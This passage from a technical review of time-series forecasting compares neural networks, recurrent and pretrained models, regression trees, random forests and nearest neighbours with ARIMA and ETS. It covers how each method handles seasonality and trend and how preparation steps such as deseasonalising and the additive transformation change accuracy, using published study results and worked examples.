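Widening the window to 12 lags gives the network the value from the same month last year but worsens the shortage of data. The monthly M3 series in the 2018 comparison had 63 to 108 training months. With 12 lags, the first year produces no training examples, which leaves only four to eight examples of each calendar month.

A network with one hidden layer has (inputs + 2) × hidden units + 1 weights. With 12 inputs and 12 hidden units, it has 169 weights, more than the number of training rows. Patil (1990), in *Neural Networks as Forecasting Experts*, tested networks with 12 inputs on about 60 monthly series from the first M competition. The mean one-step error was 12.1% with 12 hidden units and 21.1% with 24. Longer input windows also ruled out shorter series, since 61 series were long enough for 12 inputs but only 48 were long enough for 24 inputs.

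A seasonal ARIMA model needs far fewer parameters than a neural network because seasonal differencing builds the 12-month cycle into the equation. A network has to learn from the data that lag 12 matters and that most shorter lags do not.

### Trend mixed with season

When sales have a trend, the same sales figure can occur at different points in the seasonal cycle in different years. The first shop's trend adds about 25 over three years, which would raise its average sales from 112 to 137. Sales of 130 are a December peak now but would be below average by then. A network trained on raw values would have to learn the seasonal pattern separately at each level, and later values might lie outside the training range. The curved functions in its hidden units level off for extreme inputs, so its forecasts tend to flatten out at those values.

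Neural networks also have trouble with trend, even in series without seasonality. Qi and Zhang (2008), in *Trend Time–Series Modeling and Forecasting With Neural Networks*, simulated eight kinds of non-seasonal trending series, with 100 series of each kind and 250 values per series. Their networks used one to five lags. Differencing the data first usually gave better forecasts than using the raw values. For a straight-line trend with stationary noise around it, subtracting a fitted line worked best.

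### Early networks that seemed to cope

The case for training neural networks on data that has not been deseasonalised rests largely on work by Ramesh Sharda and Rajendra Patil. *A comparative study of linear and nonlinear models for aggregate retail sales* (Chu and Zhang, 2003) reports that in 1992 Sharda and Patil examined 88 seasonal series from the first M competition and concluded that networks could model seasonality directly, so deseasonalising was unnecessary.

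Patil's thesis describes the pair's first test, from 1990, in which networks made one-step forecasts for 75 series and did about as well as Autobox, the automatic ARIMA program. The networks for monthly data avoided the problem of a short window because their 24 inputs included the values from one and two years before the target month. Matching ARIMA does not show that deseasonalising is unnecessary, because a network trained on deseasonalised data might have done better still, and the thesis includes no test of one.

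Patil also looked for direct evidence that a network had learned a seasonal pattern. For one monthly series, the value 12 months before the target was positively correlated with the target in the training data and with the network's forecasts in the test data. This evidence is weak because none of the correlations in Patil's chart exceeds 0.2.

In the thesis, Patil rescaled each window to its own range, which removes most of the trend. But the output unit could only produce values between 0 and 1, and on the test data 0 and 1 stood for the lowest and highest values in the window. The network therefore could not forecast anything above the highest recent value, such as a record December in a growing series.

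### The airline data and the choice of lags

Faraway and Chatfield showed in 1998 how much the choice of lags matters. Their airline series has 144 monthly passenger totals, from 1949 to 1960, with a strong upward trend and seasonal swings that grow with the level. They fitted each model to the first 132 months and forecast the last 12, first all at once and then one step at a time. These are the typical errors (root mean squared), in thousands of passengers; the busiest month in the series had 622,000:

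| Model | Hidden units | Parameters | 12 months at once | One step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lags 1 to 4 | 2 | 13 | 221 | 29 |
| Lags 1 to 4, trend and season removed | 2 | 13 | 23 | 22 |
| Lags 1 to 13 | 2 | 31 | 30 | 24 |
| Lags 1 to 13 | 4 | 61 | 59 | 31 |
| Lags 1, 2 and 12 | 2 | 11 | 17 | 16 |
| Lags 1, 2 and 12 | 4 | 21 | 75 | 29 |
| Lags 1 and 12 | 2 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Linear regression, lags 1, 12 and 13 | – | 4 | 16 | 21 |
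| ARIMA | – | 2 | 18 | 19 |

With only the last four months as inputs, the network was useless for forecasting a year ahead. Its one-step errors were much smaller because it received each month's actual value instead of its own forecast. Replacing those inputs with the values from one and twelve months earlier cut the long-range error from 221,000 to 17,000, slightly below ARIMA's.

The second row is the most direct evidence that seasonality and trend caused the failure. When Faraway and Chatfield took logarithms, removed a straight-line trend and the monthly averages, and fitted a network of the same size with the same four lags, the error fell to 23,000.

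Including every lag up to 13 gave the network last year's value but also many unnecessary weights. The network with 61 weights had the closest fit to the training data of all the models, but its long-range error was more than three times ARIMA's. With lags 1, 2 and 12, going from two hidden units to four raised the error from 17,000 to 75,000. The larger network's function curved to fit the middle of the data, which made its forecasts for high values too low.

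The best long-range forecasts in the table come from a linear regression with four coefficients. In units of 100,000 passengers, it is approximately

$$\hat y_{t+1} = 0.03 + 0.78\,y_t + 1.07\,y_{t-11} - 0.84\,y_{t-12}$$

This is roughly last year's value for the target month plus about 0.8 times the growth over the past year, much like the small seasonal ARIMA model for the invented shop. Once a model had the right lags, little non-linearity remained for a network to capture. Faraway and Chatfield also knew of no general way to choose those lags without experience of similar series and the models that suited them.

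The networks' good results didn't last when the test became longer. With 126 training months and 18 to forecast, ARIMA's typical error was still 18,000, and none of the networks matched it. The network with lags 1 and 12 had an error of 27,000, and one with lags 1, 2, 12 and 13 had an error of 100,000. All of these results come from a single series, so we can't infer from them how often networks fail in this way.

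### Should the data be deseasonalised first?

Nelson, Hill and colleagues (1999), in *Time Series Forecasting Using Neural Networks*, compared networks trained on raw data with networks trained on deseasonalised data, using the 68 monthly series from the first M competition. The networks trained on deseasonalised data came from *Neural Network Models for Time Series Forecasts*, the 1996 study in which networks beat classical methods. On the series with seasonality, they were significantly more accurate than the networks trained on raw data. Nelson and colleagues suggested that earlier studies had conflicting results because they handled seasonality inconsistently.

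Chu and Zhang gave the network trained on raw data a better chance. They forecast total US retail sales for each year from 1995 to 1999, training on the previous ten years. For each forecast, they tried 70 networks with up to 36 inputs and 14 hidden units, and chose the one that did best on the last two years of the training period. For the deseasonalised version, they adjusted the data with the US Census Bureau's program. The ARIMA forecasts came from Forecast Pro, which selects the model automatically.

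They also tried giving the models the calendar directly. These versions had a time index and an indicator for each month as inputs, but no past sales. The mean absolute percentage errors were:

| Method | Mean, 1995–98 (%) | 1999 (%) | Mean, all five years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 1.73 | 2.30 | 1.84 |
| Network, raw data | 1.73 | 2.29 | 1.84 |
| Network, deseasonalised data | 1.58 | 1.69 | 1.60 |
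| Network, month and time index | 1.25 | 3.44 | 1.68 |
| Linear regression, month and time index | 1.36 | 5.36 | 2.16 |

The network trained on raw data matched ARIMA, as in Sharda and Patil's work, but deseasonalising the data first cut the network's error by 13%. The network trained on deseasonalised data beat ARIMA in every year except 1996. Even a network that can handle seasonality may therefore forecast better when the seasonality is removed first.

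The calendar-based network was the most accurate on average until 1999, when sales grew unusually fast. Its inputs included no recent sales, so it could not adjust to the higher level. Chu and Zhang also tried describing the season with one or two sine waves. This worked poorly, with mean errors above 4% even for the networks, because the retail pattern is not shaped like a sine wave.

Zhang and Qi (2005) later compared networks with seasonal ARIMA on more series, both simulated and real. They found that networks could not capture trend or seasonality effectively from raw values. Removing either from the data reduced the errors dramatically, and removing both worked best.

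*Quarterly Time-Series Forecasting With Neural Networks* (Zhang and Kline, 2007) tested 48 kinds of network on 756 quarterly series from M3. The networks used different combinations of lags, season indicators, sine and cosine terms and a time index, and were tested with two ways of preparing the data. Simpler networks generally did better than complex ones, and removing both seasonality and trend helped a lot. Quarterly data need only four lags to cover a full cycle, so a short window can't fully explain the gain. The shortage of data probably also matters, since even a small network must learn the pattern from a short series.

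Deseasonalising has its own risks. Chu and Zhang cite research from the 1990s which found that it can distort a series and introduce non-linear patterns. A standard adjustment also assumes that the seasonal pattern is separate from everything else. If the December peak grew only in years of strong demand, for example, fixed monthly ratios would miss this, while a network trained on raw data could in principle learn it. Taskaya-Temizel and Casey, in *A Comparative Study of Autoregressive Neural Network Hybrids*, similarly warn that combining ARIMA with a network may underestimate the relationship between the linear and non-linear parts of a series. On the short series in these studies, however, the networks usually gained more from a simpler task than they lost through an imperfect adjustment.

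ARIMA gains much less than neural networks do from seasonally adjusting the data first. *Does seasonally adjusting first help forecasting?* (freerangestats.info, 2017) used 2,977 monthly and quarterly series from M3 and a tourism competition to compare this approach with modelling the season directly. The average difference was very small.

### How much of the gap does deseasonalising close?

In the one-step test of their 2018 comparison, Makridakis and colleagues measured how each kind of preparation affected the perceptron. The Box-Cox transformation in the table, a family of power transformations that includes the logarithm, evens out swings that grow with the level of the series.

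| Preparation | sMAPE (%) | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.15 | 0.67 |
| Logarithm | 8.99 | 0.67 |
| Box-Cox | 8.97 | 0.67 |
| Straight-line trend removed | 10.43 | 0.65 |
| First differences | 11.87 | 0.86 |
| Deseasonalised | 8.16 | 0.57 |
| Box-Cox, deseasonalised | 7.96 | 0.56 |
| Deseasonalised, trend removed | 9.56 | 0.56 |
| Box-Cox, trend removed | 9.07 | 0.64 |
| Box-Cox, deseasonalised, trend removed | 8.39 | 0.55 |
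| *ARIMA, no preparation* | *7.34* | *0.47* |

Deseasonalising lowered the perceptron's MASE from 0.67 to 0.57, which closed half of the gap with ARIMA's 0.47. On sMAPE it closed 55% of the gap. The effect on seasonal series must have been larger than these averages suggest, because the team adjusted only the series that passed a test for seasonality.

No other single step helped nearly as much. Differencing, which worked so well on Qi and Zhang's non-seasonal series, made the forecasts much worse here. It removes the trend but leaves the seasonal swings, and the perceptron still had at most five lags from which to infer the month.

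Errors in the seasonal adjustment can't explain much of the remaining gap, because simple exponential smoothing used data deseasonalised in the same way and scored 0.49. The perceptron scored 0.57, no better than the 0.56 of Naive 2, which just carries the last deseasonalised value forward. Most of the remaining gap therefore comes from forecasting a non-seasonal series poorly, and the most likely cause is overfitting on such short histories.

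The short window may have hurt the networks' forecasts even after the seasonality was removed. On a noisy series, a good estimate of the current level averages many past values. Exponential smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ puts 59% of its weight on values more than five months old ($0.9^5 = 0.59$), which a five-lag network cannot use. With $\alpha = 0.3$ the share is only 17%, so the handicap would be greatest on the noisiest series, which need averaging over the longest period.

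## When can a network learn seasonality, and how else can it be supplied?

Most of the networks in the last section were trained on a single short series. Training on many series gives a network far more examples of each month, but whether it can then learn seasonality from raw data depends largely on how similar the seasonal patterns are across the series. If the patterns differ, the analyst can deseasonalise the data or add inputs that describe the time of year.

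### Recurrent networks on six datasets

Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2019), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, trained global recurrent networks with and without deseasonalising the data first. They built 36 networks by combining four designs, three kinds of recurrent unit and three training algorithms. At each step, the "stacked" design takes in a window of values and forecasts the whole horizon, so training uses the errors from every step. The other three read the full history before forecasting. One of these forecasts recursively, and two output the whole horizon at once. The team trained each network from ten sets of starting weights and took the median forecast.

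To deseasonalise the data, they took logarithms and applied STL, a method that separates trend and seasonal pattern by repeated local smoothing. They kept the seasonal pattern fixed over each series' whole history. The lowest sMAPEs (%) were:

| Dataset | Series | ARIMA | ETS | Best network, deseasonalised | Best network, not deseasonalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIF 2016 (banking and artificial) | 72 monthly | 11.70 | 11.88 | 10.23 | 13.25 |
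| M3 | 1,428 monthly | 14.25 | 14.14 | 14.11 | 15.26 |
| M4 | 48,000 monthly | 13.08 | 13.53 | 13.38 | 17.71 |
| Tourism | 366 monthly | 19.74 | 19.02 | 19.44 | 20.67 |
| NN5 (cash machines) | 111 daily | 25.91 | 21.57 | 21.53 | 22.13 |
| Wikipedia page views | 997 daily | 47.96 | 53.50 | 46.35 | 45.62 |

Deseasonalising improved all 36 networks on CIF 2016 and M3, and 34 of them on Tourism. Only two networks ran without it on M4, and their errors rose from 13.38% to 19.47% and from 14.13% to 17.71%. Deseasonalising made no significant difference on NN5, and most networks did better without it on Wikipedia.

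The table makes the networks look better than they are because, except in M4's last column, it shows only the network with the lowest test error out of at least 36 for each dataset. Even so, no network was significantly better than ARIMA or ETS on the four monthly datasets. The stacked LSTM that the team recommends for general use beat both methods on CIF 2016, Wikipedia and, narrowly, NN5, but did worse than both on the other three datasets.

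### Do the series need to share a pattern?

Hewamalage and colleagues conclude that a recurrent network can learn seasonality on its own if the series have similar seasonal patterns, cover the same dates and are long enough. NN5 meets these conditions, since its cash machine series share a strong weekly pattern over the same two years. The Tourism series are also strongly seasonal, but their patterns and dates differ, and deseasonalising them helped. The Wikipedia series have too little seasonality to test the idea.

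Another possible explanation for the NN5 result is that the networks had more seasonal cycles to learn from. Each NN5 series covers 735 days, or 105 weekly cycles, while the longest M3 monthly series contains about ten yearly cycles. A fair test needs series of equal length with the same periods, and a later study of hourly data, described below, comes close.

### A longer window, or a lag at the period

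A recurrent network can in principle remember values from before its input window, but a longer window still helps. On NN5, Hewamalage and colleagues tried windows of 9 and 70 days, which cover one and ten weekly cycles. The average sMAPEs of the nine stacked networks were:

| sMAPE (%) | 9-day window | 70-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Deseasonalised | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| Not deseasonalised | 24.2 | 22.7 |

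With the longer window, the networks no longer needed deseasonalised data. This remedy requires a long history. Ten yearly cycles of monthly data would take 120 lags, more values than many M3 series contain.

A simpler option is to include the lag at the seasonal period as an input. Martínez and Frías (2026) illustrate this in *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees* with a quarterly series that repeats 5, 5, 5, 10. If lag 1 is the only input, the best forecast after a 5 is the average of 5, 5 and 10, about 6.7, whereas using only lag 4 makes every forecast exact.

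They also tested regression trees on M4's 24,000 quarterly series. The mean MASE was 1.582 with lag 1, 1.470 with lags 1–2, 1.397 with lags 1–3 and 1.344 with lags 1–4. The fourth lag, which equals the seasonal period, brought the smallest gain. This makes sense because three lags are often enough to identify the quarter, just as eleven can identify the month in monthly data. Even with four lags, the tree was much less accurate than ETS (1.161) and ARIMA (1.165).

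Using the value from one seasonal period earlier as an input assumes that the period is a whole number of time steps and that the last cycle was typical. If a strike halved last December's sales, the input for this December is half what it should be.

### Month indicators and sine waves

Indicators give the model the date directly. Monthly data need twelve columns, with a 1 in the column for the month being forecast and 0 in the others. If a shop sells 130 units in December and 100 in every other month, a linear model can fit the pattern with a constant of 100 and a single nonzero coefficient, 30, on the December column.

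In a linear model, a month indicator has the same effect every year. If the model is global, the indicator also has the same effect in every series. If December adds 30 to a toy shop's sales and takes 30 from a garden centre's, the shared December coefficient comes out at zero. A network can let the effect vary by combining the indicator with recent values, but it has to learn how from the data.

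Indicators become unwieldy when the period is long. *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* (2026) counts 365 parameters for a yearly pattern in daily data, against 20 for ten pairs of sine and cosine terms, also called Fourier terms. For step $t$ and period $m$, the $k$-th pair is

$$\sin\left(\frac{2\pi k t}{m}\right), \qquad \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k t}{m}\right)$$

With $k = 1$ and $m = 12$, December ($t = 12$) becomes (0, 1), January becomes (0.5, 0.87) and June becomes (0, −1). December and January are therefore close together, whereas their month numbers, 12 and 1, are far apart.

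A linear model with only a few sine and cosine pairs assumes that the seasonal pattern is smooth. For the shop with the December peak, the best fit with one pair gives a December forecast of 107.5. Three pairs give 117.5, and only the full set reaches 130. A network can learn any shape from one pair, because the pair identifies the point in the cycle. But it needs plenty of data, which may be why single sine waves worked badly in Chu and Zhang's study of one retail series.

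A seasonal period doesn't have to be a whole number. A year has 52.18 weeks on average, so rounding the period to 52 shifts the pattern by almost two weeks over ten years. Hyndsight's *Forecasting weekly data* (2014) warns that ARIMA and ETS tend to forecast poorly with a period of 52. R-bloggers' *Forecasting with long seasonal periods* says one real disadvantage of Fourier terms compared with seasonal ARIMA is that they keep the seasonal pattern fixed.

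### Why long and multiple periods are hard for ARIMA

Half-hourly electricity demand has daily, weekly and yearly periods of 48, 336 and about 17,532 observations, but seasonal ARIMA allows only one seasonal period. With $m = 48$, it forecasts Saturday partly from Friday. Setting $m = 336$ compares Saturday with the previous Saturday instead, but a seasonal difference then uses up a week of data, and the yearly cycle is still missing.

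Standard software also handles long seasonal periods poorly. OTexts' *Dynamic harmonic regression* explains that seasonal ARIMA and ETS are meant for short periods such as 4 or 12. For a period of $m$, ETS must estimate $m - 1$ starting values for the seasonal pattern, and the standard R function does not accept periods above 24. The usual ARIMA routine tracks at least $m$ hidden quantities and how they vary together, which takes a table of 144 numbers for monthly data but more than 133,000 for daily data with a yearly cycle.

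In *A Fourier Based Dynamic Harmonic Regression Framework*, Sivakumar, Mithra and Samy (2026) used a seasonal ARIMA model to forecast monthly temperatures in India, with a mean error of 0.55°C. On daily temperatures in Melbourne, with a period of 365, the estimation never converged.

They recommend dynamic harmonic regression, which fits sine and cosine pairs for each period and models the remainder with a non-seasonal ARIMA. TBATS also uses such pairs, but it updates their weights after every observation, much as exponential smoothing updates the level, so the seasonal pattern can change over time. Prophet, a program from Facebook, adds together a trend, sine and cosine pairs for each period, and the effects of holidays. MSTL runs STL repeatedly to extract one seasonal pattern per period.

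Adding patterns together assumes that they don't affect one another. *ARIMA_PLUS* (2025), which describes Google's forecasting system, gives the counterexample of a day-of-week effect that is larger in summer than in winter. According to *Decomposing time series with complex seasonality* (2022), no existing decomposition method handles every such complication.

### Remove the seasonal part, or feed it in?

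*LSTM-MSNet* (Bandara, Bergmeir and Hewamalage, 2019) compared two ways a decomposition can help a network forecast series with several seasonal periods. One version subtracts the seasonal patterns, trains a global LSTM on the rest and adds the last cycle of each pattern back to the forecasts. The other keeps the seasonality in the data and gives the LSTM the seasonal value at the end of each input window as an extra input. A baseline LSTM used no decomposition.

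They used four datasets:

- 414 hourly series from M4, with daily and weekly periods
- three months of half-hourly electricity use in 300 Australian households, with the same two periods
- two years of hourly data from those households, with a yearly period as well
- hourly readings from 963 traffic sensors in the San Francisco area, with daily and weekly periods.

The mean MASEs were:

| Method | M4 | Energy, half-hourly | Energy, hourly | Traffic |
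|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no help | 1.07 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| LSTM, MSTL pattern removed | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| LSTM, MSTL pattern as input | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| LSTM, one sine and cosine pair per period | 1.02 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| TBATS | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.04 |
| Harmonic regression with ARIMA | 0.69 | 0.91 | not finished | 1.20 |

The M4 and traffic series allow a better test of the shared-pattern condition, because both have about 700 hourly values and the same two periods, and so the same number of cycles. The M4 series come from many sources and have widely different seasonal patterns. The traffic sensors have similar patterns and cover the same dates. Removing the seasonality cut the LSTM's error by a third on M4 but raised it by a fifth on traffic, which supports the condition. The test can't separate the effect of similar patterns from that of shared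 dates, since the traffic data have both. The traffic set also has more than twice as many series and a shorter horizon (24 hours against 48).

On the M4 data, removing the seasonality lowered the mean sMAPE from 14.3% to 10.7% but raised the median from 5.7% to 6.5%. Much of the improvement in the mean therefore came from avoiding very large errors on a minority of series.

On the energy and traffic data, giving the network the seasonal pattern as an input generally worked better than removing it from the data, and was less sensitive to the choice of decomposition. On the half-hourly energy data, removing the pattern gave a MASE of 0.74 with Prophet, 0.77 with MSTL and 1.30 with TBATS. With the pattern as an input, all three scored between 0.75 and 0.76. This is probably because the network can learn to give little weight to a poor seasonal estimate, whereas subtracting that estimate distorts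 the data before training.

A single sine and cosine pair per period did best on traffic, where the 30-hour input window covered a day but not a week. The weekly pair gave the LSTM the time of the week, which it would otherwise have had to retain from before the window.

Harmonic regression with ARIMA errors had the lowest mean MASE on the mixed M4 series, ahead of every version of the LSTM, but it did not finish within six days on the hourly energy data. On that data, TBATS took 38 hours and the LSTM with sine and cosine inputs took 3.5 hours.

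### When the seasonal pattern drifts

Deseasonalising with a fixed pattern causes forecast errors if the pattern changes. Suppose a shop's December sales were 30% above its normal level in the first of ten years, and this premium fell by two percentage points a year to 12% in the last. The average ratio of December sales to the normal level is 1.21. If the decline continues, next December's ratio will be 1.10, so a forecaster who uses the average and expects a normal level of 100 would forecast 121 instead of 110.

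Dividing by 1.21 also distorts the training data by making the oldest December look 7% too high and the latest 7% too low. The network then learns from a false pattern that changes sign halfway through.

STL can let the seasonal pattern evolve, but each estimate then uses fewer cycles and is noisier. *ARIMA_PLUS* adds that the changing pattern must itself be forecast. Bandara and colleagues compared removing a fixed MSTL pattern with removing an evolving one. The evolving pattern was better only on the two-year energy data, with a MASE of 0.83 against 0.91. The fixed pattern was better on the other three datasets, which cover one to three months. The true pattern has little time to change in a month of data, so an evolving estimate mostly fits noise.

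Any decomposition also needs at least two full seasonal cycles. If a shop's sales rise from 100 in January to 130 in December, one year of data can't show whether the shop is growing or has a Christmas peak. In the 2019 comparison of recurrent networks, some CIF 2016 series were shorter than two years, and STL treated them as non-seasonal.

### How networks of 2025 and 2026 cope

Recent forecasting networks, many of them pretrained on large collections of series, often rely on very long input windows to pick up seasonality. *$t_0$*, from September 2026, reports that shortening the window to the last 64 values reduced accuracy by 42% on hourly series but by only 3.7% on daily and slower ones. A window of 64 days contains nine weekly cycles, while one of 64 hours contains fewer than three daily cycles and covers less than a week.

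Long windows also help a global model distinguish between series with the same recent values, like the two shops of which only one has a January slump. Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?*, show that the best forecast in such cases is an average of the forecasts under each rule the series might follow, weighted by how likely each rule is given the window. If the next value is 9 under one rule and 1 under another, and the first rule is 90% likely given the window, the best forecast is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2.

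When recent values don't reveal which rule a series follows, a global model provably needs more past values as input than each value depends on to reach the lowest possible error. In a simulation where each value depended on the previous two, local networks came close to the lowest possible error with two lags, while a global network needed many more.

The team then tested two pretrained models, Moirai 2 and Timer-XL, on real traffic, energy and climate data. They gave each model the latest 24 values plus an older stretch that ended two weeks before those values began. On most datasets, lengthening the older stretch helped about as much as lengthening an ordinary window. Butera and colleagues take this as evidence that the models use old values to identify the series. But a gap of exactly two weeks keeps the daily and weekly cycles aligned, so the models could also have taken the seasonal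 pattern directly from the older values. A gap of ten and a half days, for example, would have distinguished better between these explanations.

Pretrained networks can still miss simple patterns. In an example from *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models on Noisy Periodic Time Series* (2025), the pretrained model Chronos beat an autoregressive model on a smooth periodic series but missed the pattern in a series that zig-zagged because it had fewer readings per cycle. Fewer readings per cycle need not make the task harder for an autoregression, because a pure sine wave with three readings per cycle follows the rule $y_{t+1} = -y_t - y_{t-1}$, which is as short as the rule for a smooth wave.

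Lengthening the window eventually stops helping. *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge* (2026) tested pretrained models on ten tasks with at least 50,000 time steps each. No model's overall score improved with a window longer than those it was trained on, and with long enough windows some models did worse than seasonal naive. This matters for yearly patterns in hourly data, where one cycle is 8,766 values, longer than the 8,192-value training window of $t_0$.

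Calendar inputs avoid this limit because they give the model the time of year without requiring a year of history. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) gives every model that accepts such inputs four Fourier terms based on the dataset's known seasonal periods.

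## How do trees, random forests and nearest neighbours forecast, and where do they fail?

Nearest neighbours, regression trees and random forests all forecast by averaging values that followed similar conditions in the past. This lets them capture irregular patterns that no simple equation describes, but it also means they cannot forecast a value outside the range of their past targets. On a rising series, their forecasts go flat unless the analyst first expresses the data relative to a recent level. With that adjustment, random forests have done about as well as ARIMA on large collections of yearly and quarterly series.

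### A nearest-neighbours forecast

Martínez, Frías and colleagues (2019), in *Time Series Forecasting with KNN in R*, work through a forecast of Nottingham's average temperature in January 1931. The input window is the 12 months of 1930, in degrees Fahrenheit. The program measures the distance between this window and every earlier run of 12 months, by squaring the difference at each position, adding up the squares and taking the square root. With $K = 2$, it keeps the two closest runs:

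| Window | Distance | Last three values | Next value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | – | 50.9, 43.0, 38.8 | To forecast |
| Closest | 6.8 | 50.2, 43.0, 37.3 | 34.8 |
| Second closest | 8.1 | 49.8, 44.4, 43.6 | 40.0 |

The forecast is the average of 34.8 and 40.0, which is 37.4. Weighting each neighbour by one over its squared distance would give about 37.0.

Both neighbours run from January to December, although the windows contain no dates, because a window that started in another month would have its summer in the wrong place and match poorly. To forecast a whole year, the program can work recursively or average, month by month, the 12 values that followed each neighbour.

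If $K$ is small, noise in one or two past values affects the forecast, and if it is large, the average includes windows that are not very similar. One rule of thumb sets $K$ to the square root of the number of rows. *An Ensemble for Automatic Time Series Forecasting With K-Nearest Neighbors* (Frías and Martínez-del-Río, 2025) found that averaging models with different settings was more accurate than choosing the setting that did best on held-out data.

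### A tree and a forest

Martínez and Frías illustrate a regression tree with an invented quarterly series whose values are close to 10, 20, 5 and 15 in the four quarters of every year. With lag 1 as the only input, the tree has four leaves:

| Lag 1 | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Below 7.5 | 15 |
| 7.5 to 13 | 20 |
| 13 to 17 | 10 |
| 17 or more | 4.9 |

The series ends in a fourth quarter with a value near 15, so the first forecast is 10. Using each forecast as the next input gives 20, then 4.9, then 15, and the seasonal pattern continues. One lag is enough here because the values of the four quarters never overlap.

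To choose each split, the algorithm tries every cut on every lag and keeps the one with the smallest total squared error when each side's average is its forecast. With one row per quarter, the values 5, 10, 15 and 20 are followed by targets of 15, 20, 10 and 5 respectively. Without a split, the squared errors around the overall average total 125. A cut between 10 and 15 lowers this to 25, while the other two cuts leave 117 and 50. The algorithm cuts between 10 and 15 first, then repeats the search within each side.

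If the splitting continues until every leaf holds one row, the tree overfits. A random forest reduces this problem by averaging hundreds of deep trees. Each tree is grown on a sample of the rows drawn with replacement, and each split considers only a random subset of the lags. Bagging, an older method, also averages trees grown on such samples but considers every lag at every split. This tends to make the trees more alike, so averaging them removes less of the error.

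Drawing rows one at a time treats them as independent, but neighbouring rows of a time series depend on each other. *Random Forests for Time Series* proposes drawing blocks of consecutive rows instead, and tests this on electricity load forecasts.

### Why a rising series gets a flat forecast

Take the series 1, 2, 3, up to 10, with three lags as inputs. The table has seven rows, from (1, 2, 3) with target 4 to (7, 8, 9) with target 10. The next three values should be 11, 12 and 13, but the forecasts are:

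| Method | Forecast for each of the next three steps |
|---|---|
| Tree with one row per leaf | 10 |
| Nearest neighbours, $K = 2$ | 9.5 |
| Random forest with many trees | At most about 9.7 |
| Tree with the default settings of Martínez and Frías's software | 7 |

The latest window, (8, 9, 10), falls into the same leaf as (7, 8, 9), so the fully grown tree forecasts 10. The next window, (9, 10, 10), falls into that leaf too. For nearest neighbours, the two closest rows have targets of 10 and 9, and these rows remain the closest at every later step.

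The forest does slightly worse than the full tree because a random sample of seven rows misses the last row about 34% of the time. A tree without that row cannot forecast more than 9, so the average over many trees is at most 0.66 × 10 + 0.34 × 9 = 9.7. The forecast of 7 comes from a tree set not to split any group of fewer than 20 rows, so it has a single leaf and forecasts the average of all seven targets.

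Adding the date as an input does not help, because every future date falls into the same leaf as the latest dates in the training data. Pritzsche (2015) shows this with simulated monthly series in *Benchmarking of Classical and Machine-Learning Algorithms*, a master's thesis from Munich. Random forests and boosted trees reproduced a fixed seasonal pattern perfectly when given the month number, but their forecasts for a trending series were flat. When the seasonal swings grew each year, their forecasts fell short of the peaks. The simulation used one noise-free series of each shape, so it demonstrates the mechanism but does not measure how much accuracy is lost on real data.

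### Measuring each window from its own level

Differencing solves the problem in this example. The changes are all 1, so any of these methods forecasts further changes of 1. Adding these changes one by one to the last value gives forecasts of 11, 12 and 13.

Martínez and Frías recommend a different repair, the additive transformation, which subtracts the mean of each input window from the target and, optionally, from the inputs. For example, the inputs (7, 8, 9) have a mean of 8, so they become (−1, 0, 1), and their target of 10 becomes 2. All seven rows become identical, so the forecast is 2 above the mean of the latest window, or 9 + 2 = 11. The next window, (9, 10, 11), has a mean of 10 and gives a forecast of 12. Subtracting the last value of each window would work equally well here, since every target would then be 1.

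Transforming the inputs also gives nearest neighbours more useful matches, because two windows with the same shape count as similar even if sales are twice as high in one of them.

The forecast's rise above the window's mean still cannot exceed the largest such rise in the past data. In the doubling series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, the largest past rise is 32 − 9.3 = 22.7. The latest window has a mean of 18.7, so the forecast cannot exceed 41.3, but the next value should be 64. Dividing by the mean instead of subtracting it gives exactly 64, but does badly on a straight line. On the series from 1 to 10, the ratio of target to mean falls from 2 to 1.25. A tree with a single leaf would use the average ratio, 1.49, and forecast 13.4 instead of 11.

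Martínez and Frías compared the repairs on M4's 23,000 yearly series, forecasting six years ahead from five lags. In about 76% of these series, the test values went outside the range of the historical values.

| Method | Mean MASE | Median MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, no repair | 7.902 | 6.579 |
| Tree, multiplicative (inputs and targets) | 4.563 | 3.301 |
| Tree, differencing where a test called for it | 4.020 | 2.667 |
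| Tree, additive (targets only) | 3.528 | 2.551 |
| Tree, additive (inputs and targets) | 3.387 | 2.468 |
| Bagging, additive | 3.346 | 2.409 |
| Random forest, additive | 3.170 | 2.277 |
| ETS | 3.444 | 2.329 |
| ARIMA | 3.401 | 2.314 |

The additive transformation more than halved the tree's error. The forest's mean error was 7% below ARIMA's, but its median error was less than 2% lower, which suggests it beat ARIMA mainly by avoiding very bad forecasts. The single tree's mean error was also slightly below ARIMA's, but its median error was 7% higher. The forest's lead over bagging is harder to interpret, because the forest had 500 trees and the bagged model had 25.

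On M4's quarterly series, the order was reversed. The forest scored 1.203 and bagging 1.248, compared with 1.165 for ARIMA and 1.161 for ETS. Seasonality is a likely reason, because a forest must learn the seasonal pattern from the lags, and some of these series had only 16 values.

### Forecasting the trend separately

Another option is to forecast the trend separately with a different model. Pritzsche extracted the trend with STL, extended it with Holt's exponential smoothing and forecast the rest with the random forest. This worked in the simulation for a linear trend with a fixed seasonal pattern, but not on real monthly data.

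The thesis compared about 200 variants of classical and machine-learning methods on M3's industry series and the Tourism data. Some of their average ranks are below, based on the median scaled error over 18 months for M3 and 24 months for Tourism. Lower is better, and a middling variant would rank about 100.

| Preparation | M3 industry, ARIMA | M3 industry, forest | Tourism, ARIMA | Tourism, forest |
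|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 98 | 85 | 90 |
| Seasonal differencing | 80 | 102 | 72 | 86 |
| Seasonal pattern removed by STL | 71 | 88 | 102 | 84 |
| Seasonal pattern removed, trend forecast separately | – | 101 | – | 128 |

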